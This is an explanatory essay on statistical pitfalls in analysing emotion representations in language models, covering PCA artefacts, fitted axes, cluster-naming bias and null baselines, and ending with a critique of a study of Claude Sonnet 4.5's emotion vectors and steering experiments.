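A second component can appear even when the items differ in only one respect. If A is 1 away from B, and B is 1 away from C, but A is only 1.4 away from C, the three can't lie on a straight line, so a map of them needs a second axis. Distances between activations could easily follow this pattern. Terror and worry have much in common, but once two emotions have little in common, moving them further apart on the one scale where they differ adds little distance.

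Diaconis and colleagues worked out what happens to evenly spaced items whose dissimilarity levels off in this way, as 1 − e⁻ᵈ for two items d apart on the gradient. For an item at position x, from 0 to 1, the first coordinate is approximately proportional to sin(3.67(x − ½)) and the second to cos(6.39(x − ½)):

| Position on the gradient | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | −0.97 | −0.79 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
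| Second component | −1.00 | −0.03 | 1.00 | −0.03 | −1.00 |

When plotted against each other, these values form an arch, which statisticians call a horseshoe. Based on the eigenvalues, the first component accounts for about 52% of the variance and the second for about 18%, so the second would look like a separate dimension even though there is only one gradient. Ecologists see the same shape when they plot species counts from sites at increasing altitude.

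*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes a related artefact in brain recordings. If every neuron carries the same bell-shaped signal at the same time, PCA returns one component. When the signal reaches the neurons at slightly different times, PCA returns additional components shaped like the signal's rate of change, even though there is still only one signal.

If terror is at 0, indifference in the middle and elation at 1, the second component separates indifference from both extremes, and most people would call it arousal. People tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more intense than neutral ones, so a correlation between the second component and arousal may come from a bent valence axis.

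Choi and Weber may have encountered this effect. They describe their emotion maps as V-shaped, with neutral at the point and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms, and note that recent research in psychology supports such a shape over a circle. But their distances were classifier accuracies, which can't exceed 1. In Gemma-2-9B they averaged above 0.9 at every layer, so most pairs were close to the maximum, and distances that level off in this way bend a gradient into an arch. Isomap, a method that measures distance along a curved surface, appeared to unroll the arch into a line ordered more clearly by valence. That fits a single gradient, though it doesn't rule out a second one. The two-dimensional maps also leave out most of the variation. The participation ratio, which measures how many components share the variance, was about 17 out of a possible 19 for Gemma's 20 emotions.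 Choi and Weber accordingly claim only that a few axes stand out from the rest, not that the emotions lie on a simple low-dimensional surface.

Principal components form a full circle only when the underlying gradient returns to its starting point. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied words such as the months, which occur together at a rate that depends mainly on the time between them. They proved that the components of word embeddings trained on such data follow sine and cosine waves. For the months, the first two waves have equal variance and form a circle, while for historical years, which don't wrap around, they form an open loop. Both shapes appeared in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside language models. The circle of months remained even when the researchers removed the data on how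 often months occur together, because words like "ski" still linked each month to its season.

A circle of this kind is real structure, but it has no privileged axes. The January–July and April–October axes describe it equally well, so PCA has no basis for ranking one above the other. If emotions lay evenly around a circle, PCA would likewise have no basis for ranking valence above arousal. When valence clearly dominates, as it does in most emotion studies, the layout is more like a stretched cloud or an arch.

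A claim that a plot is circular also needs a baseline. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, fitted circles to plots of 27 emotion vectors and divided the points' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect ring would score infinity, and points spread evenly over a disc would score 2.83. The three models scored 4.08, 3.13 and 2.76, so only the first, Llama 3.1 8B, was well above the value for a filled disc.

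An analyst can test whether the second component is a separate dimension or just a curved function of the first by comparing emotions that are equally unpleasant but differ in intensity, such as rage and gloom. A single valence gradient would put them in the same place. The third component also helps, because a single gradient would produce an S-shape when the third component is plotted against the first.

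### Three ways to match human ratings

The simplest way to compare a principal component with human ratings is to choose the component in advance, usually the first, and correlate it with the ratings. To be significant at the 5% level, the correlation has to reach 0.38 in either direction with 27 emotions, but only 0.15 with 171.

Many analysts instead look for the component that best matches a human dimension. With 27 emotions, the best of ten unrelated components reaches a correlation of about 0.52 one time in twenty, so 0.52 becomes the threshold. Searching over layers raises it further. Sun and colleagues report that the first component correlated with valence at up to 0.89, far above any such threshold. No single component correlated with arousal above 0.54, which is hardly more than a search through random components could produce.

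The third way is to construct an axis that matches the ratings. Sun and colleagues asked each model to rate the 27 emotion labels for valence and arousal, then used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to find the combination of components that best reproduced the ratings. In Llama the correlations rose to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. But a regression can also reproduce ratings unrelated to the vectors. With n items and p predictors, ordinary regression on random predictors explains p/(n − 1) of the variance on average. For ten predictors and 27 ratings, that is 10/26, or 38%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.62.

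| Random predictors | Typical correlation with 27 ratings | Exceeded one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 26 | 1 | always 1 |

With all 26 components, an analyst could find a perfect axis for the number of letters in each emotion's name. Ridge regression reduces this overfitting but does not eliminate it. A plot on fitted axes also tends to copy the layout of the ratings. If the ratings form a rough circle and the axes reproduce them at 0.97 and 0.87, the emotion vectors will form a rough circle too. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method aligns the axes with the ratings by construction, but add that this does not guarantee a circle.

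A fitted axis can only be validated on items that were not used to fit it. Sun and colleagues projected 44,728 English words onto Llama's axes and compared the results with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, each at its best layer. The valence axis clearly generalises, but the arousal axis accounts for only about 5% of the variation between words. Its p-value is tiny, but with this many words even a very weak correlation would produce one. The drop from 0.87 may not all be due to overfitting, since the axes came from Reddit comments and the test used isolated words, whose intensity depends more on context. Adding the arousal axis to Llama's activations also made the generated text more intense with almost no change in valence, which is evidence in the axis's favour.

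A closer test would leave out one emotion at a time, fit the axis to the other 26 and predict the missing rating. Even this is too easy if near-synonyms stay in. A regression fitted to "afraid" has already used almost the same data as "scared", so the analyst should leave out whole families of emotions together.

A component can also match a human scale well and still measure something else. Diaconis and colleagues compared their ordering of House members with a political group's ratings of how liberal each member was, and the two mostly agreed. But two Republicans with identical ratings of 15% were 125 places apart in the ordering. Each had taken the liberal side on three of the group's twenty chosen votes, but not on the same three, and they had none in common. The ordering reflected who voted with whom, which usually correlates with ideology but is distinct from it.

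### Rotating towards a target

Psychologists argued over fitted axes half a century ago. J. P. Guilford's structure-of-intellect model divided intelligence into 120 abilities, one for each combination of five mental operations, four kinds of content and six kinds of product. The evidence came from factor analysis, a relative of PCA that explains the correlations between tests with a smaller number of underlying factors. The factors can be rotated without changing how well they explain the correlations, so the researcher has to choose a rotation. Guilford's group often chose a Procrustes rotation, which brings the factors as close as possible to the pattern the theory predicts.

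Horn showed in 1967, in *On Subjectivity in Factor Analysis*, that this kind of rotation could make even random data appear to support a theory. In 1973 Horn and Knapp made up theories by randomly assigning the tests in Guilford's own data to factors. They rotated the factors towards each theory and found support about as convincing as the support for Guilford's. Guilford defended his model in the same journal the next year, and Horn and Knapp wrote a reply that Psychometrika lists as "Thirty wrongs do not make a right".

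Horn and Knapp had shown that the evidence for Guilford's model was weak, but not that the model was false. Deciding that required a test the model could fail. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) tested how well the model and a rival each reproduced seven of the Guilford group's datasets. Neither fitted when the factors had to be uncorrelated, as Guilford had long assumed they were. With correlated factors, Guilford's model fitted better than the rival, which gave its defenders some support but required them to drop one of its assumptions.

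How much a rotation can be bent towards a theory depends on how many angles it can adjust. Rotating 20 factors involves 190 angles, and rotating a two-dimensional map involves one. This makes Procrustes alignment of two maps a much more modest procedure. The analyst centres both maps, then rotates, reflects and rescales one of them to bring matching items as close together as possible. If X holds the model's coordinates and Y the human ratings, with one row per emotion, the best fit is

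R² = (σ₁ + σ₂)²/(‖X‖²‖Y‖²),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the singular values of XᵀY, which measure how strongly the two maps covary, and ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X. An R² of 1 means that the maps have the same shape.

Even when the alignment allows only a rotation and a reflection, unrelated maps can partly match by chance. For 17 emotions spread equally along both axes, unrelated maps reach an R² of about 0.09 on average, and at least 0.23 one time in twenty. These figures depend on the shape of the maps, so shuffling the emotion labels on one map is a safer test. The test is fair only if the analyst repeats the whole alignment for each shuffle, because the real map was also rotated and reflected to fit.

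Choi and Weber did this with 2,000 shuffles for 17 emotions that had human ratings of valence and arousal. The match was significant at 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and at 17 of Mistral-7B's 32 layers, including the last 14. A lucky choice of layer can't explain a result this widespread, though neighbouring layers are too similar to count as separate confirmations.

The shuffles test whether the map is related to the ratings at all, and a match on valence alone could be enough to pass. If both maps spread equally along two axes, and the model's map matched valence perfectly but had a random second axis, R² would average about 0.37, well above the 0.23 rarely exceeded by chance. To test arousal separately, the analyst can shuffle labels only among emotions of similar valence. Every shuffled map then keeps most of the match on valence, so only a real match on arousal can raise the original map's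 score above the shuffled scores.

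## Researcher degrees of freedom and the naming of clusters

Suppose an analyst wants to compare clusters of emotion words with a human taxonomy and considers only options that most reviewers would accept. The options multiply:

| Choice | Options | Analyses so far |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 14 layers in the middle of the model | 14 |
| Centring | subtract the mean vector or not | 28 |
| Distance | Euclidean, cosine, correlation | 84 |
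| Linkage | single, complete, average, Ward | 336 |
| Cluster number | k from 2 to 10 | 3,024 |
| Item list | all words, no near-synonyms, only words with human ratings | 9,072 |

Some of these 9,072 analyses are duplicates, because subtracting the mean doesn't change Euclidean distances, and others are mistakes, because Ward's method is correct only for Euclidean distances. Removing them leaves 6,048. If the activations had nothing to do with the taxonomy, about 300 of these would on average pass a test at the 5% level. Similar analyses tend to pass or fail together, so an analyst might find almost none that pass in one model and a thousand in the next.

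Such choices are called researcher degrees of freedom. They bias the published result when the data influence which analysis the reader gets to see.

### One analysis can be enough

An analyst who ran only one of the 6,048 analyses may feel safe from this problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why that is often a mistake. They write a test result as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for the analysis choices. A researcher can arrive at φ in several ways:

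- The researcher fixes φ before seeing the data.
- The researcher sees the data, makes sensible choices and runs one test, but would have chosen differently if the data had been different. The result is then T(y; φ(y)).
- The researcher runs many tests and reports the best one, which people usually call fishing.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no effect. It therefore depends on what the researcher would have done with other datasets, and the standard calculation assumes the same analysis choices for all of them. Gelman and Loken argue that researchers whom critics suspect of fishing have often run only one test, but made choices in it that depended on the data. Their p-value is then wrong even if they truthfully say that they ran only one analysis.

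Gelman and Loken discuss a study that used men's arm circumference as a proxy for strength and compared it with their views on redistributing wealth. Its main finding was that larger arms were more strongly associated with opposition to redistribution among men of high social status. In the American sample, this result became significant only after the researchers dropped two unreliable questions from the attitude scale. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but the researchers made this one in response to the data, just as an analyst might drop three odd words from the list after looking at a dendrogram.

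For the six emotion words, reporting the better of average and complete linkage matters as much as an open search. It raised the share of random splits that match equally well from 4 in 10 to 6 in 10.

Suppose a more careful analyst looks at the human taxonomy first, sees that it keeps E and F together, and runs only average linkage because that method gives the pair its own cluster. If the taxonomy had separated E from F but kept A with B, the analyst would have chosen complete linkage for the same reason. This analyst runs only one test but would find an equally good match on the same 6 splits, so the correct p-value is still 0.6.

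Gelman and Loken add that the problem shrinks when real differences are large and measurements are precise. The contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions appears in so many analyses that the criticism barely weakens the evidence for it. The criticism is much more serious for a claim that a model has exactly six families of emotion.

### Repeating the selection in the null baseline

When the analyst chose the best result by a rule, label shuffling can correct for the choice if the analyst applies the same rule after each shuffle. This is feasible even with 6,048 analyses. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, so the analyst computes the partitions only once, then scores all of them against each set of shuffled labels and keeps the highest score from each set. A thousand shuffles require about six million scores, which an ordinary computer can handle.

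Chance scores vary more in some analyses than in others, so the noisiest analyses would produce the best score in most shuffles. To avoid this, the analyst can convert each score into a p-value for its own analysis before picking the smallest.

A null baseline is easier to run if it leaves out the selection step. *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026) clustered runs of Llama models on emotional and neutral prompts, using features of a signal recorded during each run. For its null test, it used the feature that had worked best, randomly labeled runs of a single kind, and clustered them again. For the 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged 0.531 with random labels (standard deviation 0.019) and was 0.609 with the real labels.

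That test does not account for the choice of the best feature. To do so, it would have to score all the features against each random labelling and keep the best score each time. The omission may not matter much here, because the real score is about four standard deviations above the null average. If the null scores are roughly bell-shaped, picking the best of a few dozen features would rarely produce such a gap. For a smaller model, the same comparison gave 0.544, which was within the range for random labels.

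Shuffling cannot correct for a choice the analyst made by eye, such as picking a layer because its clusters "made sense", since nobody can repeat that judgment on a thousand shuffles.

### How the Rock algorithm came out ahead

Ullmann, Beer and colleagues (2022), in *Over-optimistic evaluation and reporting of novel cluster algorithms*, deliberately made a clustering algorithm look better than it was. The algorithm, Rock, moves each point step by step towards the average of its nearest neighbours, then groups points that end up close together. Its inventors had presented it as promising in 2019, but later studies had found that it was not generally better than its competitors. The inventors agreed to this use of it.

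The team first tuned the data, using Two Moons, a standard artificial dataset in which the points form two interlocking crescents. An optimiser made 100 attempts to find the sample size and jitter (random displacement of the points) that gave Rock the largest lead over the best of four rivals. With 1,000 points and a jitter of 0.15, Rock's average AMI was 0.79, which was 0.36 higher than the best rival's.

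Much of this lead depended on the settings. At a jitter of 0.05, Rock did worse than DBSCAN, a rival that groups points in dense regions. At 0.25 and above, Rock was only slightly ahead of the other three. The results also depended on the random numbers used to generate each dataset. At a jitter of 0.05, Rock matched DBSCAN on some of 100 generated datasets, so a researcher who generated only one could have got that result by luck without knowing it. On a dataset of rings, Rock led by 0.18, but its own AMI was only 0.18 and the rivals scored zero. Ullmann and colleagues note that a researcher short of space might leave that dataset out.

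Rock's lead also depended on how the competing algorithms were set up. The team had run DBSCAN with fixed, conventional settings, and its AMI on the dataset chosen for Rock was 0.0007. After the team tuned DBSCAN's two parameters, its AMI rose to 0.83. Tuning Rock in the same way left it at 0.79, because the team had already chosen the data to suit Rock's usual setting. Rock's large lead therefore came from the comparison and not from the algorithm. The remaining difference of 0.04 does not show that DBSCAN is better, since Rock's score had a standard deviation of 0.16 across the ten datasets.

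A human taxonomy can gain the same kind of advantage. Suppose an analyst finds the layer, linkage and k at which moral foundations theory fits best, then scores morality-as-cooperation at those settings. The comparison favors moral foundations theory because the settings were chosen to suit it. It is fair only if the analyst runs the same search for the best settings for both theories.

### Bacteria and their families

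Ullmann, Peschel and colleagues (2023), in *Over-optimism in unsupervised microbiome analysis*, measured how much of a selected match disappears on new data. One of their tasks closely resembles comparing a model's clusters with human categories. They grouped genera of gut bacteria by how their abundance varies from person to person, in the hope that the clusters would match the families biologists assign the genera to.

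The study imitated a researcher who tries 58 combinations of methods on one group of people and keeps the one with the highest ARI. It then applied the winning combination to a second group from the same project. It repeated this for 50 random pairs of groups at each sample size:

| People in each group | Average fall in agreement with the families | ARI between the clusters from the two groups |
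|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 0.36 |
| 250 | 22% | 0.51 |
| 500 | 21% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 19% | 0.76 |

The falls are small in absolute terms, between 0.035 and 0.054, because the selected ARI was only about 0.18. But they persist even with 4,000 people. The clusters also changed, so two researchers with different samples could report similar agreement with the families while grouping the bacteria differently.

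In another of the study's tasks, which involved no human taxonomy, the imitated researcher looked for types of people with similar gut bacteria, choosing among 31 combinations by silhouette score. On new data, the score fell by 20% with 100 people and by 7% with 3,500. In both tasks, scores tended to fall less when the researcher tried only five combinations.

Ullmann and colleagues point out that the combinations may come from different researchers. If 58 teams each try one and only the best result is published, readers see the same inflated score, even though no team chose among several results.

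The figures for bacteria may understate the risk for concept vectors. Both groups of people carried the same genera, so the test showed whether a match held for new people, not for new bacteria. Testing concept vectors on new stories about the same 171 emotion words is similarly mild.

### Names written after the fact

The analyst usually names the clusters after seeing them. The name tends to describe what the most typical members have in common, and a reader who sees only the name cannot tell which members don't fit.

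An invented cluster contains ten words: afraid, scared, terrified, nervous, worried, alert, surprised, ashamed, restless and awestruck. Many people would call it "fear", although only the first five words clearly belong. If three more fear words are in other clusters, the name fits five of the cluster's ten words, and the cluster contains five of the eight fear words. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined, is 5/13, or 0.38. The analyst could choose "agitation" to cover more of the ten words, but that name would also describe rage and excitement, which may be in other clusters.

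*Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) describes this problem for automatic naming. Language models usually name one cluster at a time, so they can give two clusters the same name or choose one too vague to identify its cluster. Names drawn from key terms can have the same weakness. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, divided human genes into 107 clusters according to descriptions of what the genes do. One cluster was named "gene expression regulation in cancer" and another "oncogenic regulation in cancer". Each name may suit its cluster, but few readers could tell from the names which genes belong in which cluster.

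In the same study, 33 of the 107 clusters had no significant overlap with established categories of gene function. Tan and colleagues suggest that some of these may be functional groups that existing schemes have missed. They could be right, but no result can count against the clusters if researchers treat a match as confirmation and a mismatch as a discovery.

Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, measured how well names fit gene clusters. They gave 300 clusters from experiments to GPT-4, then a leading model, which named 135 and left the rest unnamed. They then compared each named cluster with the set of all human genes associated with its name. Only 42 of the names had a Jaccard index of at least 0.1, and 21 reached 0.2. A low value can mean that the name leaves out most of the cluster or that it applies to many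 genes outside it.

The standard statistical method, which looks for known categories that are over-represented in a cluster, named 229 of the 300, but only 4 of its names reached 0.2. Its most significant name for one cluster of 16 proteins was "negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion". That category contains only five genes, three of which were in the cluster. Most of the cluster's other proteins were related to a system that marks proteins for destruction.

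### Names for random groups

Giving a namer random groups shows how easily it finds a theme where there is none. Hu and colleagues gave five language models sets of randomly chosen genes and told them to answer "system of unrelated proteins" if they had no confidence in a common function. GPT-4 gave that answer for 87% of the random sets, and it rated its confidence as at least medium for 96% of its analyses of real sets. The other four models often reported confidence about random sets. The standard statistical method found a significant name for 27% of the random sets.

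Tan and colleagues ran a similar test with a later model, GPT-4o, with less reassuring results. They gradually replaced the genes in 4,146 real sets with random ones and asked the model for up to five functions each time. Its average confidence was 0.75 for the real sets and 0.69 for the entirely random ones. In one example, it gave five names to a random set, with confidence scores between 0.50 and 0.70. Asking for several functions may have made the model more likely to offer something, but the two studies used different models and prompts, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

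Tan and colleagues also tested the names statistically. They turned the descriptions of each name and every gene into vectors, then checked whether the name was closer to the genes in its set than to other genes. The name was closer for 83.2% of real sets, 43.2% of sets in which half the genes were random, and 6.4% of fully random sets. The names therefore contained information that the confidence scores did not reflect.

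Both models are now out of date, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. Anyone who uses a language model to name clusters can test this by adding random groups of the same sizes and reporting how many the model names.

### Explanations of untrained networks

A name can describe a group accurately without being evidence of what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units at a time. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept. To name a unit, they show a language model the texts on which the unit is most active and ask what these have in common. This is similar to naming a cluster from its most typical members.

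To score an explanation, the researchers mark some words in new examples and ask a language model to use the explanation to judge whether the marks show where the unit was active. The more often the model is right, the higher the score. Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to versions whose weights they had randomised in several ways. The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for smaller ones. In a control where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared, scores fell to near chance.

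The control suggests why the random networks scored so well. A random network still processes the same word consistently, so a unit can respond to one particular word, and the explanation "responds to the word 'fear'" would be correct and score highly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, while most units in random ones responded to only one or a few tokens. Training therefore made a difference that the explanation scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is insufficient evidence of learned concepts, not that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

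For named clusters, the equivalent check is to have the same namer label clusters from an untrained copy of the model. If those names fit just as well, the quality of the names is no evidence of what the model learned.

### Reporting everything or deciding in advance

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results, often as a curve of scores from lowest to highest with the choices marked underneath. Readers can then see whether a match holds in most analyses or only at one layer with one linkage method. Such work is rare for clustering. *Evaluation of clustering results and novel cluster algorithms* (Ullmann, 2022) mentions one exception, a study by Beijers and colleagues of how the choice of method affects the number of clusters in a psychiatric dataset.

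The result of a multiverse analysis still depends on which combinations the analyst includes. If a match appears at 10 of 14 layers and the other choices don't affect it, it holds in 71% of the analyses. Leaving out the four layers where it fails raises this to 100%. Neither percentage is a p-value, because the analyses are not independent. To get a p-value, the analyst can shuffle the labels, rerun the whole set many times, and count how often the shuffled labels produce at least as many matches.

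When a full multiverse is too much work, a short statement about what else the researcher tried is better than nothing. Hennig and Coretto wrote one, headed "Declaration of selection bias", and *How many clusters?* reproduces its admission about their unsuccessful trials. They also included the first simulation they had tried, although their method was not clearly the best there. A study that reports only its best layer could add a similar statement about the other layers.

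Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the results. It directly addresses the problem that Gelman and Loken describe by fixing φ, the analysis choices, in advance. The plan may still be a bad one, and a vague plan leaves many choices open. Preregistration is also hard to verify for open models, since anyone can compute the activations privately before registering. In a new field, researchers may not know enough to choose a layer or a distance measure sensibly in advance.

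### Choosing on one half and testing on the other

Splitting the data allows researchers to explore and test in the same study. They can try any analysis on one half, then pick one and run it once on the other half. This corrects even for choices made by eye, which shuffling can't do. The correction fails if they see a poor result, change the method and retest on the second half.

Some sets of concepts are too small to split. With two equal categories, even a perfect match needs at least eight concepts to be statistically significant, so a study that splits its concepts in half needs sixteen, and there are only six moral foundations. Splitting the sentences about each concept instead would test only whether the result holds for new sentences.

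Ullmann and colleagues warn in the Rock study that splitting the data also can't show whether a match would hold in data from a different source. If one model wrote all the stories, both halves contain its habits, and a match that comes from those habits will pass the test.

### Blind matching

An analyst can test the names by giving raters the clusters and names in random order and asking them to match each name to a cluster. With ten clusters, a rater who guesses gets one match right on average and four or more only about 2% of the time. Adding decoys, which are groups or names that aren't part of the result, makes the test harder. Random groups of words are enough to check whether the real clusters have a recognisable theme, but checking whether a name is specific requires groups that nearly fit it, such as neighbouring clusters.

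Hu and colleagues ran an automated test of this kind on known gene sets, comparing each name from GPT-4 with all 11,943 names in a standard catalogue. For a set catalogued as "response to X-ray", GPT-4 produced "DNA damage response and repair", which was closer in meaning to the catalogue name than to 99% of the others. For 60% of the sets, the catalogue name was among the 5% closest to GPT-4's name. For about a third of the rest, GPT-4's name matched a broader category.

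To find members that don't fit a cluster's name, the analyst can name the cluster from a random half of its members, then ask raters, using only that name, to pick out the other half from a list that also includes words from other clusters. If the analyst named the invented fear cluster from "afraid", "scared", "terrified", "nervous" and "alert", raters would probably find "worried" but miss "ashamed" and "awestruck".

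Blind matching shows only that a name describes the members of a group. The six emotion words produced five different partitions, all easy to name, and blind raters could probably match names to groups in every one. Raters also already know the human categories. A person who has learned the textbook families of emotion will readily recognise them, and so will a language model, as when Claude named the clusters of its own emotion vectors.

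### Exploration that admits what it is

Researchers may reply that clustering is a tool for exploration, and that strict rules would stop them from noticing anything unexpected. The critics largely agree. Gelman and Loken consider it "completely reasonable" to refine a hypothesis in light of the data and say they have often done so themselves. Ullmann and colleagues write in the microbiome study that trying several methods is natural in exploratory work, and that preregistration may not suit it. They ask researchers doing this work to say that it is exploratory, report that they tried several methods, and not show only the best results.

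This is a good defence of a paper that offers its clusters as a hypothesis, but not of one that reports an uncorrected p-value after free exploration, or that states in its abstract that the model's emotions "fall into" the families of a psychological theory.

Language model researchers have less excuse than most for stopping at exploratory analysis. A psychiatrist who finds three types of patient may wait years for a second sample. Someone who finds six families of emotion in an open model can write down the layer, linkage method and number of clusters, choose new words, have a different model write the stories, and run the fixed analysis within days.

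## Emotion studies

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported that the emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fall into recognisable groups, vary mainly along valence and arousal, and change the model's behaviour when added to its activations. The evidence for the first finding is much weaker than for the other two.

### Ten clusters in Claude

The team ran k-means on the 171 emotion vectors with several values of k and presented the result for k = 10. Claude, which had also written the stories, named the clusters. The last column below lists members that seem to fit their cluster's name poorly.

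| Claude's name | Words | Typical members | Less obvious members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | ecstatic, happy, joyful | |
| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, relaxed, serene | |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | grateful, kind, loving | relieved, satisfied |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | proud, smug, triumphant | spiteful, vengeful, vindictive |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | amused, playful | |
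| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, tired, weary | restless |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant | |
| Hostile Anger | 25 | angry, furious, hostile | skeptical |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | afraid, panicked, terrified | amazed, awestruck, disgusted, surprised |
| Despair and Shame | 32 | ashamed, miserable, sad | infatuated, nostalgic, reflective |

Most of these groups make sense, and a reader who saw only their names would probably agree that the model sorts emotions much as people do. The full word lists fit the textbook schemes less well. Of Ekman's six basic emotions, anger, joy and sadness each get a cluster, but fear, disgust and surprise share a cluster of 41 words, almost a quarter of the total. Eleven of those words describe surprise or confusion, such as "puzzled" and "dumbstruck". The valence-arousal scheme describes this cluster no better, since it includes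 both "awestruck", which is usually pleasant, and "terrified", which is not.

"Sudden bodily reactions" might describe the large cluster as well as "Fear and Overwhelm" does. The prompt asked for bodily sensations, and the paper prints five sample stories each for "afraid" and "surprised". In both sets, hearts race and people drop things (a coffee cup and a sheet of paper in the stories about fear, a card in one about surprise). The stories' content may also explain the vengeful words in the pride cluster, because in two of the five sample stories about pride the narrator looks forward to showing off to a sibling. Ten or fifteen stories out of 205,200 cannot establish either reading, but they show how easily other names could replace Claude's.

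The paper's sections on the geometry of the vectors give no agreement score for the clusters and no comparison with shuffled labels, random groups or plain word embeddings. Shuffled labels would be a weak baseline because the list contains so many near-synonyms. Clustering again without the near-synonyms, or asking Claude to name random groups as well, would be more informative.

None of this refutes Sofroniew and colleagues, who call the geometry unsurprising and use it only as a sanity check on the vectors. The list of cluster members is good enough evidence for that check, but it is poor evidence that Claude has six or ten families of emotion.

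### Valence and arousal in 45 words

The first principal component of the 171 vectors explained 26% of their variance, and the second explained 15%. For the 45 words that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with the valence ratings, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with the arousal ratings.

Chance is not a serious explanation for these correlations, even if they were the best results of a search. The team examined 14 layers and noted that arousal occupies a mix of the second and third components, depending on the layer. If they had tried three components at every layer against both ratings, they would have computed 84 correlations. With 45 words, the largest of 84 unrelated correlations would exceed about 0.49 at most one time in twenty, and both results are well above that. The 45 words are not fully independent because some are near-synonyms,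 but even if they were worth only 25 independent words, the threshold would be 0.64, still below both correlations.

The size of the arousal correlation is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.80, so arousal ratings could account for between a fifth and nearly two-thirds of the variation along the second component.

The second component may be only a bent valence axis, with both emotional extremes at one end and neutral states at the other. The words at its ends are evidence against this. "Enthusiastic" and "outraged" are at one end, as expected on a bent axis, but "fulfilled" is at the other end with "nostalgic". "Fulfilled" is clearly pleasant, so if the component were only a bent valence axis, the word would be nearer to "enthusiastic". Comparing all the strongly pleasant words would test this properly.

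The correlations therefore show that the arrangement of the vectors follows two properties that people also perceive in emotions, but not how much of this comes from Claude and how much from the words in the stories. Running the same principal component analysis on averaged word vectors, like those Barenholtz used, would settle this and take little compute.

The arrangement did hold in a different kind of text. In a second dataset, Claude wrote dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly assigned emotion. The team computed one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another for the emotion of the other person. The two sets pointed in almost perpendicular directions, but the similarities among the 171 emotions were much the same in both sets as in the vectors from the stories.

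The two sets also had different effects. When the researchers added the speaker's "afraid" vector to the activations during a greeting, Claude produced a frightened plea for help. Adding the other person's "afraid" vector made it offer reassurance instead. Sets of vectors with different roles can therefore both match the human map of emotions, so an analyst cannot tell a set's role from its map.

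### What steering adds

To test whether the model uses the vectors, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. They listed 64 activities, ranging from explaining science in simple terms to helping someone defraud the elderly. They asked Claude to choose between the activities in every possible pair, in both orders, and converted the 4,032 choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

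Some vectors tracked these preferences before any steering. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its score tended to be (r = 0.71), and the reverse held for "hostile" (r = −0.74). The team then steered on half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been an even match for its rival would now win 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across 35 vectors, the better a vector had tracked preferences beforehand, the larger its steering effect tended to be (r = 0.85).

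This is real evidence that the directions affect the model's choices, but the steering strength complicates the result. The team used a strength of 0.5, half the typical size of the activations. In a separate test at that strength, Claude's answers no longer seemed to reflect what the activity was. Asked to describe defrauding the elderly while "blissful" was active, it wrote about making someone's day brighter. At 0.3, its answer still identified the fraud but called it delightful. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model no longer responding to the question asked. That alone would be unlikely to produce the correlation of 0.85, though, since it gives no reason for pleasant vectors to raise scores and unpleasant ones to lower them.

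The same experiments include an example of information that is present but not used. The vectors' activity correlated with Claude's preferences about equally strongly at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in a range of middle layers. Correlations alone would have given an analyst no reason to single out those layers.

Most of the preference effect seems to come from valence. When Claude rated the 171 words for pleasantness, its ratings correlated at 0.76 with how well each word's vector tracked preferences. Claude's ratings are a fair substitute for human ones, since the two correlated at 0.92 on the 45 words that had both. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model uses something like valence. It is not evidence about the clusters, because its results did not depend on k-means.

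Steering could test whether the clusters matter to the computation. "Vindictive" is in the same cluster as "proud", while "hostile" is in another. If the clusters matter, steering with "vindictive" should affect behaviour more like steering with "proud" does. If only the individual directions matter, the effect will probably resemble that of "hostile".

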